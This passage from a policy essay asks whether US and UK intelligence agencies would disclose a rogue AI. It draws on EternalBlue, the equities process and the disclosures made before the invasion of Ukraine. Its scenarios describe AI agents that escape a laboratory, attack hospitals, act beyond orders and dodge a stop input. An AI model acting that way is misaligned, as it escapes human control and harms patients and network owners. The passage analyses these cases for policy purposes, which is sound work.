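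In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began releasing stolen NSA tools. The leak helped create the demand for openness about the equities process, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack. In June a second program, NotPetya, spread partly through the same flaw. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, lists both attacks among the pressures that led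 the US government to publish its equities charter.

The NSA benefited from the flaw for five years, and hospitals suffered the consequences. Earlier disclosure wouldn't have protected every victim, because many hadn't installed a fix that had been available for two months. But it would have given them years rather than weeks to install it, and in that time many machines would have been replaced with ones that already had the fix.

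In January 2020 the NSA did the opposite with a flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, which prove that a website or a software update comes from the organisation it claims to. An organisation that issues certificates has a secret number d and a public key Q, related by

Q = dG

where G is a standard starting point on a curve. Anyone can look up Q and G, but working out d from them would take far too long. Windows checked that the Q in a certificate matched the one it trusted, but it did not properly check that the certificate used the standard G. A forger could therefore supply a different starting point, G′ = Q, together with the secret number d′ = 1. Then d′G′ = Q, and Windows would accept the forger as the owner of the trusted key.

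The NSA reported this flaw to Microsoft and, for the first time, let Microsoft credit the agency publicly. Microsoft had seen no attacks that used the flaw before it released the fix. Within two days of the release, outside researchers had published working forgeries.

It isn't clear why the NSA treated the two flaws differently. EternalBlue gave it direct entry to a vast number of machines, whereas forged certificates are mainly useful to someone who can also intercept a victim's traffic or trick the victim into opening a file. The NSA had also learned from WannaCry how much damage a lost tool could do. But both flaws affected software that American companies and government offices used every day, and a stated preference for disclosure did not lead the NSA to reveal EternalBlue around 2012, when it was already using it. The public knows about EternalBlue because somebody stole it and about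 the certificate flaw because the NSA chose to disclose it, so any collection of cases would leave out flaws that the agency kept, used and never lost.

### When AI finds the flaws

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States must change how it decides which software flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI will find so many more of them. Michael Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House. Jason Healey, a scholar at Columbia University, has worked in the White House twice, and neither man opposes government hacking on principle.

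Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 23,000 flaws in open-source software within six weeks of launching a project built around Anthropic's Mythos model. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the total number of flaws disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If government teams with similar models found flaws at one-hundredth the rate of Anthropic's project, the Equities Review Board would have about 165 new flaws to consider at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 27 hours.

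The board could leave most flaws to junior staff. Forkast points out that CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use has not grown in step with the number discovered, so most new flaws may never matter to either side. The government could disclose those automatically and debate only the valuable ones. That would limit the board's workload, but reviewers would still have to identify the valuable flaws quickly, and they would probably need AI to do it.

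AI also changes how long a secret flaw stays secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied about 200 flaws and the tools that exploited them. These lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed them publicly. In a typical stockpile, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 percent within a year. The study could not count flaws that other governments had found and kept secret, so the share found by others was probably higher. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used data on browsers and other common software and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year.

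If the yearly chance of rediscovery is p and stays constant, the chance that a flaw remains secret for n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At RAND's yearly rate of 5.7 percent, a flaw has about a 75 percent chance of lasting five years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent, that chance would fall to about 3 percent. The 50 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, but it is hard to doubt that the rate is rising. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Schneier on Security, Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them, so no attacker can use them again, including any agency that had been saving one.

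An agency that keeps a flaw in 2026 therefore gets less use out of it than it would have in 2012, and runs a greater risk that a rival finds it too. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI-enabled discovery in both the United States and China. But Ofonagoro's *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (2026) reports an argument by the cryptographer Matthew Green that companies might use AI to fix flaws so fast that governments run short of them. An agency with only a few good flaws left would probably guard them more carefully than one with hundreds.

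Disclosure also carries risks, because attackers study fixes to learn what was broken. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, writes that five years earlier about ten months passed between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack. By July 2026 the gap was three hours, while organisations still took 243 days on average to install fixes. An official could reasonably worry that reporting a flaw would let criminals with AI models exploit it, though this is a weak reason for secrecy if a rogue AI is already using the flaw.

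### Gold Eagle

The White House has built a separate channel for flaws that AI discovers, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. It did so under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and the NSA and CISA participate. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate AI scanning and help decide which flaws need attention first. The law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lists it among the new options for companies that want to share flaws found by advanced models.

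Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises about the Gold Eagle clearinghouse were overblown, although it could help organisations decide what to fix first. The NSA is also involved in the project. If a researcher reported a flaw to the clearinghouse before its maker knew about it, the government would hold a new zero-day vulnerability with an obvious offensive use for the NSA. Companies may hesitate to take part unless the government rules out such use.

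If a rogue AI were exploiting a software flaw, an agency could use Gold Eagle to spread word of the flaw quickly. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, and the agency could do so without telling anyone that a rogue AI was involved.

### A sighting in front of the board

Suppose the NSA has an implant on a server in Asia and sees an AI agent there breaking into hospitals in three countries. Intercepted messages suggest that the agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and that nobody is directing it. The NSA also copies the agent's weights. Only some of what the NSA has learned would count as a vulnerability under the 2017 charter, which defines the term as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit and excludes poor configuration and the misuse of features that work as designed.

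| What the NSA has learned | Would the process cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters hospitals through an unknown flaw in a remote-access product | Yes | The maker doesn't know about the flaw and could fix it |
| The agent logs in with stolen passwords | No | The product works as its maker intended |
| One hospital left a database open to the internet | No | The charter excludes poor configuration |
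| The agent got out through a gap in the laboratory's test environment | Perhaps | A bug in the containment software would count, but careless setup would not |
| A certain input makes the agent stop | Perhaps | This is a weakness in a system, but the developer may no longer control the copies |
| The agent exists and nobody is directing it | No | This is a fact about a threat |
| The agent's weights and its habits | No | Neither is a flaw that a software maker could fix |

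The remote-access flaw would have a good chance of being disclosed, because a hostile AI system is already using it against hospitals and the NSA would gain little by keeping it. But the NSA would only have to tell the product's maker how the flaw works, not how it found the flaw or who was exploiting it. The maker would issue a fix, and hospitals would install it over the following months without learning that an AI agent had been in their networks. The sighting would stay secret even if the review process strongly favored disclosure and worked as intended.

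The input that stops the agent is a harder case. If it also disables the Chinese laboratory's commercial models, customers who depend on those models would benefit from a fix. But the NSA would want to leave the weakness unfixed so that it could halt the escaped copies. Those copies wouldn't receive the laboratory's updates, but an agent that read a public description of the weakness might learn to filter the input out. The charter allows compromises, such as warning allies secretly or giving users protective advice without describing the flaw.

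Neither country appears to have published a procedure that makes officials weigh whether to disclose a rogue AI's existence, weights or behaviour. Some American rules cover parts of this decision. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the government to set up ways of sharing signs of malicious activity, including declassified ones, and a description of how an agent behaves on a network could qualify. But the Act lets officials protect sources and methods, and Congress let it lapse in 2025 before reviving it for short periods, so anyone relying on it would need to check that it was still in force. A 2015 intelligence directive requires agencies to warn people who face an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. It is meant to protect particular victims, and lawyers might dispute whether an AI can act intentionally. In their October 2026 guidance,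 NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to notify the government of control incidents but do not commit the government to telling anyone else.

The existence of a rogue AI would therefore fall under the ordinary classification rules. The Treasury and the Department of Energy have a vote on whether to disclose a flaw in a hospital's software, but they might never hear about the AI agent that was using it.

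### Why an agency might want to keep the agent

An agency with a copy of a rogue AI could run it on a sealed network and watch how it gets past defences. If a foreign laboratory built the AI, the agency could also use the copy to measure the laboratory's capabilities, which would be valuable as long as the laboratory didn't know the agency had it. Both uses give officials a reason to delay an announcement even after the danger has passed.

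Intelligence agencies might also want to use a rogue AI themselves. States have done this with captured hacking tools. In May 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group it called Buckeye had used versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, several months before the Shadow Brokers released any. Symantec thought the group had most likely seen the tools during an NSA attack and built its own versions from the traces. If so, the Chinese operators had discovered a serious threat to Windows users everywhere and used it in their own attacks without telling anyone.

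The comparison is weaker for a rogue AI, because an ordinary hacking tool does what its operator tells it. An agent that has already acted without instructions is a poor choice for a secret mission, and an agency would have to retrain it and then trust the retraining. If the agency already has access to better models from American companies, it gains little by taking that risk. It seems more likely to want to study a rogue AI than to reuse it, at least until one turns up that can do something no other model can.

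There is good evidence that the military wants its own autonomous agents. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents from ECHOTRIBBLE, a program through which Army Cyber Command plans to deploy AI agents against adversaries' computer systems. The command told potential contractors that the program was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Biddle calls the program nascent, and a day after his article, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* that the Army had chosen a bid. The interest extends beyond the Army. An August issue of disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) discusses a presidential memorandum on offensive work by private companies, which one security expert called "a pretty big shift in US cyber policy".

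Because of ECHOTRIBBLE, some officials would have something to lose if the government published a good method for detecting autonomous agents, though this doesn't prove that anyone would hide a rogue AI. Suppose an agency noticed that after a failed command, a rogue agent tries variations in a characteristic order and at a characteristic speed. A U.S. government agent built on a similar model might behave the same way. If the agency published the pattern so that hospitals could look for the rogue agent, foreign militaries could use it to look for the American one.

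How much this matters depends on how alike the agents are. In August 2020 the NSA and FBI published a long description of Drovorub, a hacking tool used by Russian military intelligence, with rules that defenders could load into their security software to find it. This did little to hinder American hackers, who had no reason to use Drovorub. With AI agents, the agency could try to publish only the signs specific to one system, such as the addresses it contacts, but an AI could change those most easily. The signs most useful to defenders may be the ones that many agents share.

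### When the agent is the government's own

The government would be most reluctant to speak if it had launched the agent itself. A military agent might, for example, enter an adversary's network on orders, then attack a shipping company without being told to. The second attack would meet the US agencies' own definition of significant uninstructed action, and if the operators could no longer stop the agent, it would be a rogue AI. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that AI systems had already been seen to "knowingly attack systems that were not intended targets".

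Announcing such an accident would mean admitting to a secret operation, perhaps against a country the United States was not at war with. The shipping company's government might demand compensation or retaliate. The ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment would do little to prevent secrecy, because officials would also have a real operation to protect.

Stuxnet is a partial precedent. The United States and Israel reportedly built this program to wreck centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, and in 2010 it spread to computers around the world. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in June 2012 that President Obama and his advisers learned that it had escaped, considered ending the operation, and decided to continue. The US government did not publicly warn the owners of the infected machines. A security company in Belarus found the program, and private researchers worked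 out what it did. Neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

Stuxnet's builders designed it to damage only one kind of equipment, which limited the harm elsewhere and reduced the drawbacks of staying silent. Officials would have no such assurance about an AI agent that chose its own targets, so they might warn potential victims sooner, although they could do so without admitting where the agent came from.

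A government AI agent could also strain the equities process without going rogue. A September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two zero-day vulnerabilities on its own during an evaluation. If a military agent found one during an operation, it might exploit the flaw and continue the operation before anyone read the log. The charter applies once the government knows about a flaw, and it was written for people, who would realize they had found one.

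### Agencies that also defend

Agencies also have defensive duties, which the argument from offensive value can obscure. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the NCSC exists to help Britain defend itself. People in these jobs look good when they warn others in time. In 2019 the NCSC reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft that could have let a program spread by itself, much as WannaCry had. Microsoft considered the flaw so serious that it issued fixes even for versions it no longer supported. More recently, the NSA acted defensively in December 2026, when it issued an advisory telling federal agencies to change their cryptography at once. Cimpanu (2026), in *NSA urges immediate PQC transition*, says the advisory "came out of the blue".

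A rogue AI would also threaten the NSA's own offensive operations. It could break into a server where the agency had an implant and set off alarms that exposed the implant, or it could copy the agency's tools, as Buckeye apparently did. Officials who value these operations might then want to remove the AI as quickly as their defensive colleagues do, and they would need help from cloud companies and network owners. That gives them a reason to tell those companies and owners what they need to know to act, which might be much less than the public would want to know.

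## The case for disclosure: the United States and Britain before the invasion of Ukraine

Politicians have the final say over what intelligence agencies keep secret. An American president can declassify almost anything, and a British minister can authorise a release. Both need other people's support, and they tend to publish intelligence when they think it will help them win it. In 1962 John F. Kennedy's administration showed the United Nations aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in 1986 Ronald Reagan's used intercepted messages to blame Libya for bombing a discotheque in West Berlin. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) cites both as precedents. The Arcos affair is another example, because Baldwin read out the telegrams to justify breaking off relations with Moscow.

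If leaders behave this way, a sighting of rogue AI has a good chance of becoming public, because a leader who wanted to stop such a system would need help from an unusual number of people. Cloud companies would have to search their machines, hospitals and banks would have to check their networks, and foreign governments would have to do the same in their own countries. None of them could help much without being told about the danger. The agency that made the sighting might still object, but the leader would have other concerns and would not be bound by its advice.

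The best evidence for this view comes from the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, when the United States and Britain repeatedly published new intelligence about Russia's plans. Rovner (2022), in *Intelligence and War*, called their secret services "remarkably conspicuous". The episode is the leading modern case of strategic disclosure, the publication of intelligence to serve a policy aim.

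### From private warnings to public ones

American agencies noticed Russian troops massing near Ukraine in April 2021 and relaxed when Moscow said it would send them home. Jones, in a study for the US Army War College, reports that they became alarmed again after an unusually large Russian exercise in September. In mid-October, President Biden's advisers used intercepts, human sources and satellite images to brief him on a Russian plan to attack on several fronts, take Kyiv and remove President Volodymyr Zelensky.

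Biden began with private warnings. At the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October, he told the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy some of what the intelligence showed, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. A few days later he sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell Vladimir Putin that Washington knew about the plan and would punish him for carrying it out. Putin was isolating himself on the Black Sea coast because of Covid-19, so Burns spoke to him by telephone from Moscow. According to Shaun Walker's account for *The Guardian*, which the Taipei Times reprinted, Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship. When Burns got home, he told Biden that Putin would invade.

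In mid-November Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, gave NATO the same warning in Brussels, where most allies doubted it. Biden told his staff to share as much as they could with allied governments and suggested declassifying some of the material for the public.

The first public release came on 3 December 2021, when the White House arranged for *The Washington Post* to receive a declassified document and a map with satellite photographs. Officials told the newspaper that Russia might attack early in 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops, organised into about 100 battalion groups. Fifty of the groups were already in place.

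In January the two governments turned to Russia's political plans. On 14 January American officials announced that Russia had sent operatives to stage a false-flag attack in eastern Ukraine, an attack on Russia's own side that Ukraine would appear to have carried out. On 20 January the United States publicly accused four Ukrainians, including two sitting members of parliament, of acting for Russia. Two days later Britain's Foreign Office said that Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, as the head of a puppet government. According to Walker, Murayev was so marginal that many people found the claim absurd. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv, so nobody found out whether Moscow would have installed him.

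On 3 February the State Department said Russia was planning to make a propaganda video showing the aftermath of a fake massacre of Russian speakers. It would use corpses, actors playing mourners, and Ukrainian equipment and Turkish-made drones as props. The timing would have been convenient for Russia, because its parliament was about to consider recognising two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent.

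The warnings then became more urgent. On 11 February Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told Americans to leave Ukraine because the attack could come at any time. When Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops, American officials replied that it had added about 7,000. On 17 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council how he expected the invasion to unfold, and Britain's Ministry of Defence posted a map of likely invasion routes on Twitter.

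The map was an early example of the ministry's public intelligence updates. Huminski reports that the team behind them had planned a temporary effort and was surprised by the demand from journalists, ministers and the public. The team had to take on more staff and was still posting almost every day in September 2023.

### How officials prepared the releases

By law, the Director of National Intelligence oversees the sharing of intelligence with foreign governments. But most senior intelligence and military officials thought only the president could decide this case, because it might involve a war between Russia and Ukraine. Biden decided to disclose, and Sullivan then worked out with the intelligence chiefs how to downgrade the reports, which means rewriting or reclassifying them so that people with lower clearance, or none, could receive them.

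Requests to release intelligence usually came from policy officials. A team from several departments picked out classified reports whose release might spoil a Russian plan or persuade an ally, and sent them to the intelligence agencies. Specialists there chose which facts could be released and removed anything that showed how the agencies had learned them. Haines told Walker that officials from different agencies could "weigh in" on every release. The agencies remained uneasy about publishing some of their most sensitive material, but assigned extra people to check the drafts.

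Jones also describes eight principles the administration wrote for such releases. A release had to serve a defined policy aim, fit in with other measures such as sanctions, and give priority to working with allies. It had to contain something unavailable in open sources and be credible and understandable to its audience. Officials had to weigh the benefit against the risk to sources and use the agencies' normal channels for coordination. Very little in that list depends on the adversary being a state, so officials could apply it to a rogue AI if they had a policy for the release to serve.

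The process could also move fast. On the evening of 22 February, senior officials learned in a meeting that the full invasion was about to begin and that Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, was still in the State Department building after seeing Blinken. Two officials left the room to write something he could be shown, and one of them, Brett Holmgren, got it cleared within 15 minutes. Getting permission to release a partner's report normally takes an agency much longer. It helped that Haines was in the meeting and that the text was meant only for Kuleba.

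The agencies mostly held back the raw material, such as the intercepts themselves. Even allies often received the most sensitive reports with their origin disguised, and one European foreign minister told Walker that the Americans had asked to be taken at their word. Kennedy's officials had made a similar choice in 1962, when they showed photographs of Cuba taken by a U-2 spy plane but did not reveal that they were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer. Harrington (2022) points out in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond* that Moscow already knew about the plane, so showing the photographs gave away little. In 2021 companies were already selling satellite pictures of the Russian troops, which let Biden's officials talk about the build-up without exposing a source.

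Memories of 2014 help explain why these officials accepted the risk that remained. That year, Russian soldiers in masks and unmarked uniforms seized Crimea while Moscow denied any part in it. Reporters on the ground had a good idea who the soldiers were, but Western governments were slow to respond, and Russia soon annexed the peninsula. Sullivan and several of his colleagues were serving in the Obama administration then, and Biden, as vice president, handled much of its diplomacy with Ukraine. They had seen a late response fail, so they didn't regard silence as the safe choice. Officials dealing with a rogue AI would have no such memory unless they believed that silence had made an earlier AI incident worse.

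### Deterring the invasion

*Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, an article on the wartime releases, describes real-time disclosure as a way to deter an adversary, counter its stories and apply diplomatic pressure. The campaign failed to deter Putin from invading Ukraine.

Jones thinks it was unreasonable to expect anything else. A government can deter an attack by threatening to punish the attacker or by convincing the attacker that the attack will fail. Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight, so the punishment would be mainly economic sanctions, which Putin believed Russia could withstand. Putin also expected to win quickly, and learning that the United States knew his plan gave him little reason to think it would fail. Huminski also doubts that anything short of Ukraine's surrender would have stopped him.

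The political scientists Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman have studied "coercive disclosure", the use of public exposure to put pressure on an adversary. One of their main examples is Israel. In September 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about three sites in Beirut where, he said, the militant group Hezbollah was making its missiles more accurate. That December, he said the sites had closed. Exposure can have this effect because a secret site is less useful once everybody knows where it is, and because others, such as foreign governments and the adversary's own public, may press for a change. Jones draws on their work to argue that exposure didn't change Russia's mind about invading Ukraine because Russia was too determined and cared too little about the damage to its image.

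Jones does credit the disclosures with delaying the attack, by spreading distrust among Russian officials and forcing them to rework their plans. Blinken also believed that publicity had held Putin back for a while, but the evidence is thin. American agencies expected the invasion around 16 or 17 February, and it came on the 24th. Publicity may have delayed Putin, but the forecast may also have been a week off. Some officials had expected him to wait until the Winter Olympics in Beijing ended on 20 February. Intercepts reportedly showed that Russian officers were disturbed to see their plans in the press, but that doesn't establish that the schedule changed.

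### Spoiling the pretexts

Officials and journalists called the warnings about staged attacks "prebuttals" because they answered Russian claims before Russia made them. Huminski thinks the warnings may have prevented some of the planned provocations. Few people in Washington or London would have believed a video of a fake massacre if they had read about the actors and props two weeks earlier.

But if a government exposes a plot and the plot never happens, it is hard to tell whether the warning worked or the intelligence was wrong. Harrington raised this problem a few days after the invasion, using the staged video as his example. It can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that the plot was real, judged before the warning, and let s be the chance that a real plotter gives up after reading about it. If no video appears, the chance that the plot was real becomes

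ps / (1 − p + ps)

Suppose that analysts are 80 percent sure the plot is real and think there is a 75 percent chance that a plotter would give up once exposed. If the video doesn't appear, the chance that the plot was real falls only to 75 percent. If they think there is only a 10 percent chance that a plotter would give up, it falls to about 29 percent. So two people can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the missing video if they disagree about how much publicity affects plotters.

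Blinken accepted this risk in his speech to the Security Council. He said that if Russia did not invade, his government would be relieved and would gladly accept criticism for having been wrong.

Russia kept producing pretexts even after the warnings. In the last days before the invasion, it blamed Ukraine for a car bombing in the east and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive incident. The warnings probably made Western governments quicker to dismiss these claims. Huminski adds that Russia may not have needed a pretext, and that its intended audience may not have been the West. The disclosure campaign was much less successful at shaping opinion in India, China and the global South.

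### Uniting the allies

The campaign had the most effect on America's allies. Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, note that governments generally use intelligence to inform their own officials, but here Britain and the United States used it to influence outsiders, both privately and publicly. After about a month of briefings, the doubtful NATO governments agreed to start planning for an invasion, though they still disagreed with the American analysis. Several countries agreed on sanctions shortly before the attack, and allies were sending Ukraine more weapons within two days of it. Both Jones and Huminski think the allies would have responded more slowly without the warnings.

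It is harder to say how much the publicity added to the private briefings. One European official told Walker about getting a classified briefing from the Americans and reading the same information in *The New York Times* a few hours later. Publication at least made it difficult for governments to quietly ignore the warning, since their own voters had seen it. But the French, German and Ukrainian governments doubted that there would be a full-scale invasion almost until it began. The invasion did more to change their minds than any document, so some of the unity that officials credit to disclosure must have come from the invasion instead.

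Much of the evidence also comes from people who ran the campaign and have reason to judge it favorably. Jones relies on published Western sources, many of them interviews with Biden's advisers. The interviewees did admit that they made a large mistake in expecting Russia to take Kyiv within days or weeks. They had a lot of intelligence about Russia's plan but much less about whether its army could carry it out.

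The American releases suggest that publishing intelligence does not always end an agency's access quickly, which favours disclosure. On 22 February, eleven weeks after the first release, American officials could still show Kuleba exactly where Russian tanks were warming their engines. Either Russia had not found the sources or it had been unable to shut them all down in time. The longer-term damage is unknown, and Huminski expects that Russia has hunted for the sources ever since.

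### Will governments do it again?

Jones does not think disclosure on this scale will become normal, because the agencies still worry about their sources. He quotes Burns, who expected the practice to continue if governments made it "the exception, not the rule". Huminski also calls the crisis unique, but he expects the United States to publish intelligence in a similar way if China prepares to invade Taiwan, and he thinks politicians and the public may come to demand such releases even in lesser crises. David Gioe, a historian of intelligence, and Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the practice holds both promise and danger.

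Washington has already used the method on China, warning allies in 2022 and again in 2023 that Beijing was considering sending weapons to Russia, as Jones recounts. These warnings took much less organization than the campaign before the invasion, and they suggest that officials had come to see the method as one they could use when it suited them.

The prediction that disclosure will remain exceptional is little help in judging whether agencies would reveal a rogue AI, because a confirmed case would be an exceptional event. An official who believed that agencies should publish secrets only in the gravest emergencies could easily count this as one. It matters more whether the conditions that made disclosure attractive in 2022 would be present.

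### A rogue AI has no reputation to lose

Biden hoped that publicity would deter Putin, who traded with the countries that might impose sanctions and cared enough about appearances to plan fake attacks. Publicity couldn't deter a rogue AI in the same way, because the AI would have no trade to lose and no public to answer to. Officials might hope to embarrass the laboratory or government it came from, but neither would necessarily be able to regain control of it. This difference only partly weakens the comparison, since deterrence was the aim that the Ukraine campaign failed to achieve.

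Exposure might still ruin the AI's operations, much as publicity can ruin a secret missile site. But other people would have to do the work:

- its developer could provide the original weights and logs, so that others could recognise copies;
- hosts, the companies that rent out servers, could find the machines it was using and cut them off;
- defenders could replace stolen passwords and close the flaws it was exploiting;
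- allied governments could order companies in their own countries to help, and could avoid mistaking the AI's attacks for those of another state.

The Ukraine campaign also included less famous disclosures about cyberattacks. In January 2022 the NSA and its partners published advisories about the attacks Ukraine was facing, so that American companies could protect themselves. Companies could use this information whether or not its release embarrassed Russia. On 18 February Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on Ukrainian banks three days earlier. She said that machines linked to the service had sent large volumes of traffic to Ukrainian addresses, and that the United States had shared the underlying intelligence with Ukraine and European partners.

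Some of these audiences are small enough to reach privately. A government can telephone one developer and the largest cloud companies in a morning. But if the AI might be on the servers of any of several thousand small hosting firms, or in the network of any hospital, the government can't list everyone who has to act and needs to go public. A president who wanted new powers from Congress, such as the authority to shut down data centres, would also need to explain why.

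### Troops, satellites and a date

Russia could not hide tens of thousands of soldiers. By the time Biden published any intelligence, commercial satellites had photographed the build-up, and people living along the railway lines were posting videos of passing tanks. As Harrington notes, the public could see a good deal of what Russia was able to do but much less of what it intended, and secret intelligence filled that gap. A rogue AI could leave a similar gap. Companies might see break-ins on their networks without knowing whether a person was behind them, and an agency that had read the developer's messages could tell them that the AI was acting on its own.

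Public evidence of a rogue AI would be much weaker, though. A stolen password suggests an ordinary criminal, so it wouldn't cause alarm by itself as a column of tanks near a border does.

Satellite companies and amateur investigators also checked the American claims. Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, published its evidence and methods in a way that no intelligence agency could. Private security researchers might do the same for a rogue AI, as they did for Stuxnet. But cloud companies usually have to keep their customers' data confidential, whereas satellite companies can sell their pictures to anyone. Researchers would also need to know which machines to examine, and publishing a list would alert the AI. A cloud company could publish its own findings instead, but these might confirm only that an AI was active on its servers, not that it was acting without an operator.

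Disclosure was easier because the invasion had a date, even if analysts kept getting it wrong. A secret war plan loses much of its intelligence value once the war begins, so officials gave up less by publishing as February went on. The date also meant that everyone would soon find out who was right. With a rogue AI, there might be no such date, so an unsure agency would have no deadline for publishing. If it did publish, the AI might go quiet. As with the missing video, the public then couldn't tell whether the warning had worked or been wrong, and there might never be an event like the invasion to settle the question. But if an AI were already shutting down hospitals, officials would have an urgent reason to publish.

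### A leader who wants publicity

The agencies published the intelligence because Biden wanted them to, not on their own initiative, so the case for expecting disclosure about rogue AI depends on a similar leader being in office. Biden had a clear policy that publicity would help, decades of experience with intelligence, and an adversary he was willing to blame. His staff could also tell people how to act on the information, by advising allies to prepare sanctions and Americans to leave Ukraine.

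A president who learned of a rogue AI might have no remedy to announce. Disclosure would then alarm people without giving them anything useful to do, and it might cause a financial panic. The president would have a stronger reason to disclose once officials had prepared instructions for hosts and defenders, so the timing may depend as much on those preparations as on the quality of the intelligence.

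Zelensky received many of the same warnings as Biden's allies, but he worried that talk of war would wreck Ukraine's economy and government before Russia invaded. On 19 January 2022, a week after Burns had flown to Kyiv to brief him, he released a video telling Ukrainians to stay calm and not to rush out for food and matches. He did this partly because he doubted the intelligence, but he also had a political reason to play down the threat. A president whose country's economy relied heavily on AI companies might have a similar reason to keep quiet about a rogue AI, at least until the damage became too obvious to deny.

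## The case for warning without showing the evidence

Between silence and a disclosure campaign like Biden's, officials can also tell people what to fear, or only what to do, and withhold how the government knows. This lets an agency leave out most of what would expose its source, while a leader can still get some help from cloud companies. Officials also protect themselves this way, because they can point to their warning if a rogue AI later does damage, and their colleagues have little reason to complain as long as the source survives.

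Such warnings vary in how much they leave out. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American officials held back their intercepts but described Russia's plan in detail. An agency that had seen a rogue AI could announce that an AI that nobody controlled was breaking into hospital computers, or it could describe the break-ins without mentioning AI. It could also just tell hospitals to change their passwords by Friday, which might protect patients without anyone outside government learning that a rogue AI existed.

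### Ways to warn

American intelligence reports often include a section that people with lower clearance may read. Officials call it a tearline, because an officer could once tear off the bottom of the page and hand it over. Under a 2012 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, a tearline should give the substance of a report without identifying its sources or methods. An analyst might write above the line that engineers at a certain laboratory were discussing an agent's escape in their group chat, and below it that automated intruders are exploiting a certain remote-access product and hospitals should disconnect it.

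The 9/11 Commission recommended that analysts separate information from its source when they first write a report, and begin with the version they can share most widely. This saves time in an emergency because nobody has to rewrite the report before sending it out. But the shareable version, called a tearline, is little use if the information itself reveals the source, as it might if only nine engineers knew about the escape.

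Agencies reach more people with joint security advisories, public documents that describe a threat and recommend defences. In May 2023 agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published one about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that hid in American infrastructure networks by using administrative tools already installed there. They listed commands the group had used, so that network owners could search for them, but did not say which agency had learned what. Because so many agencies signed the advisory, the group would have had trouble telling whose source had found it.

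Many advisories contain no secrets. In NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), for example, three American agencies repeated experts' long-standing warning that attackers could target sensitive data now and decrypt it later with quantum computers. Because agencies publish so much routine advice, they can include a recommendation based on a secret discovery without attracting much attention.

If only a few companies need to act, officials can brief them privately. Tom Gjelten reported for NPR in May 2012 that the US government had been giving chief executives one-day security clearances to hear about threats to their industries. At one session, officials described how an attacker could make computers useless by corrupting the software that starts them up, and manufacturers then began changing their designs. A government could brief the largest cloud companies about a rogue AI in the same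 way. But the executives would have to instruct engineers who hadn't heard the briefing, and might struggle to justify an expensive shutdown to them.

A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn people whose lives are in danger. It protects foreigners as well as Americans, and it covers threats to a building or business as well as to a named person. An agency may deliver the warning anonymously to protect its source. But senior officers can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger sources, methods or operations, so the directive doesn't settle the hardest cases.

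Outsiders also have difficulty finding out whether an agency has complied. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two free-speech groups sued for records that would show whether American agencies had known of a threat to him and warned him. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the agencies to neither confirm nor deny having such records.

### Telling an international body in confidence

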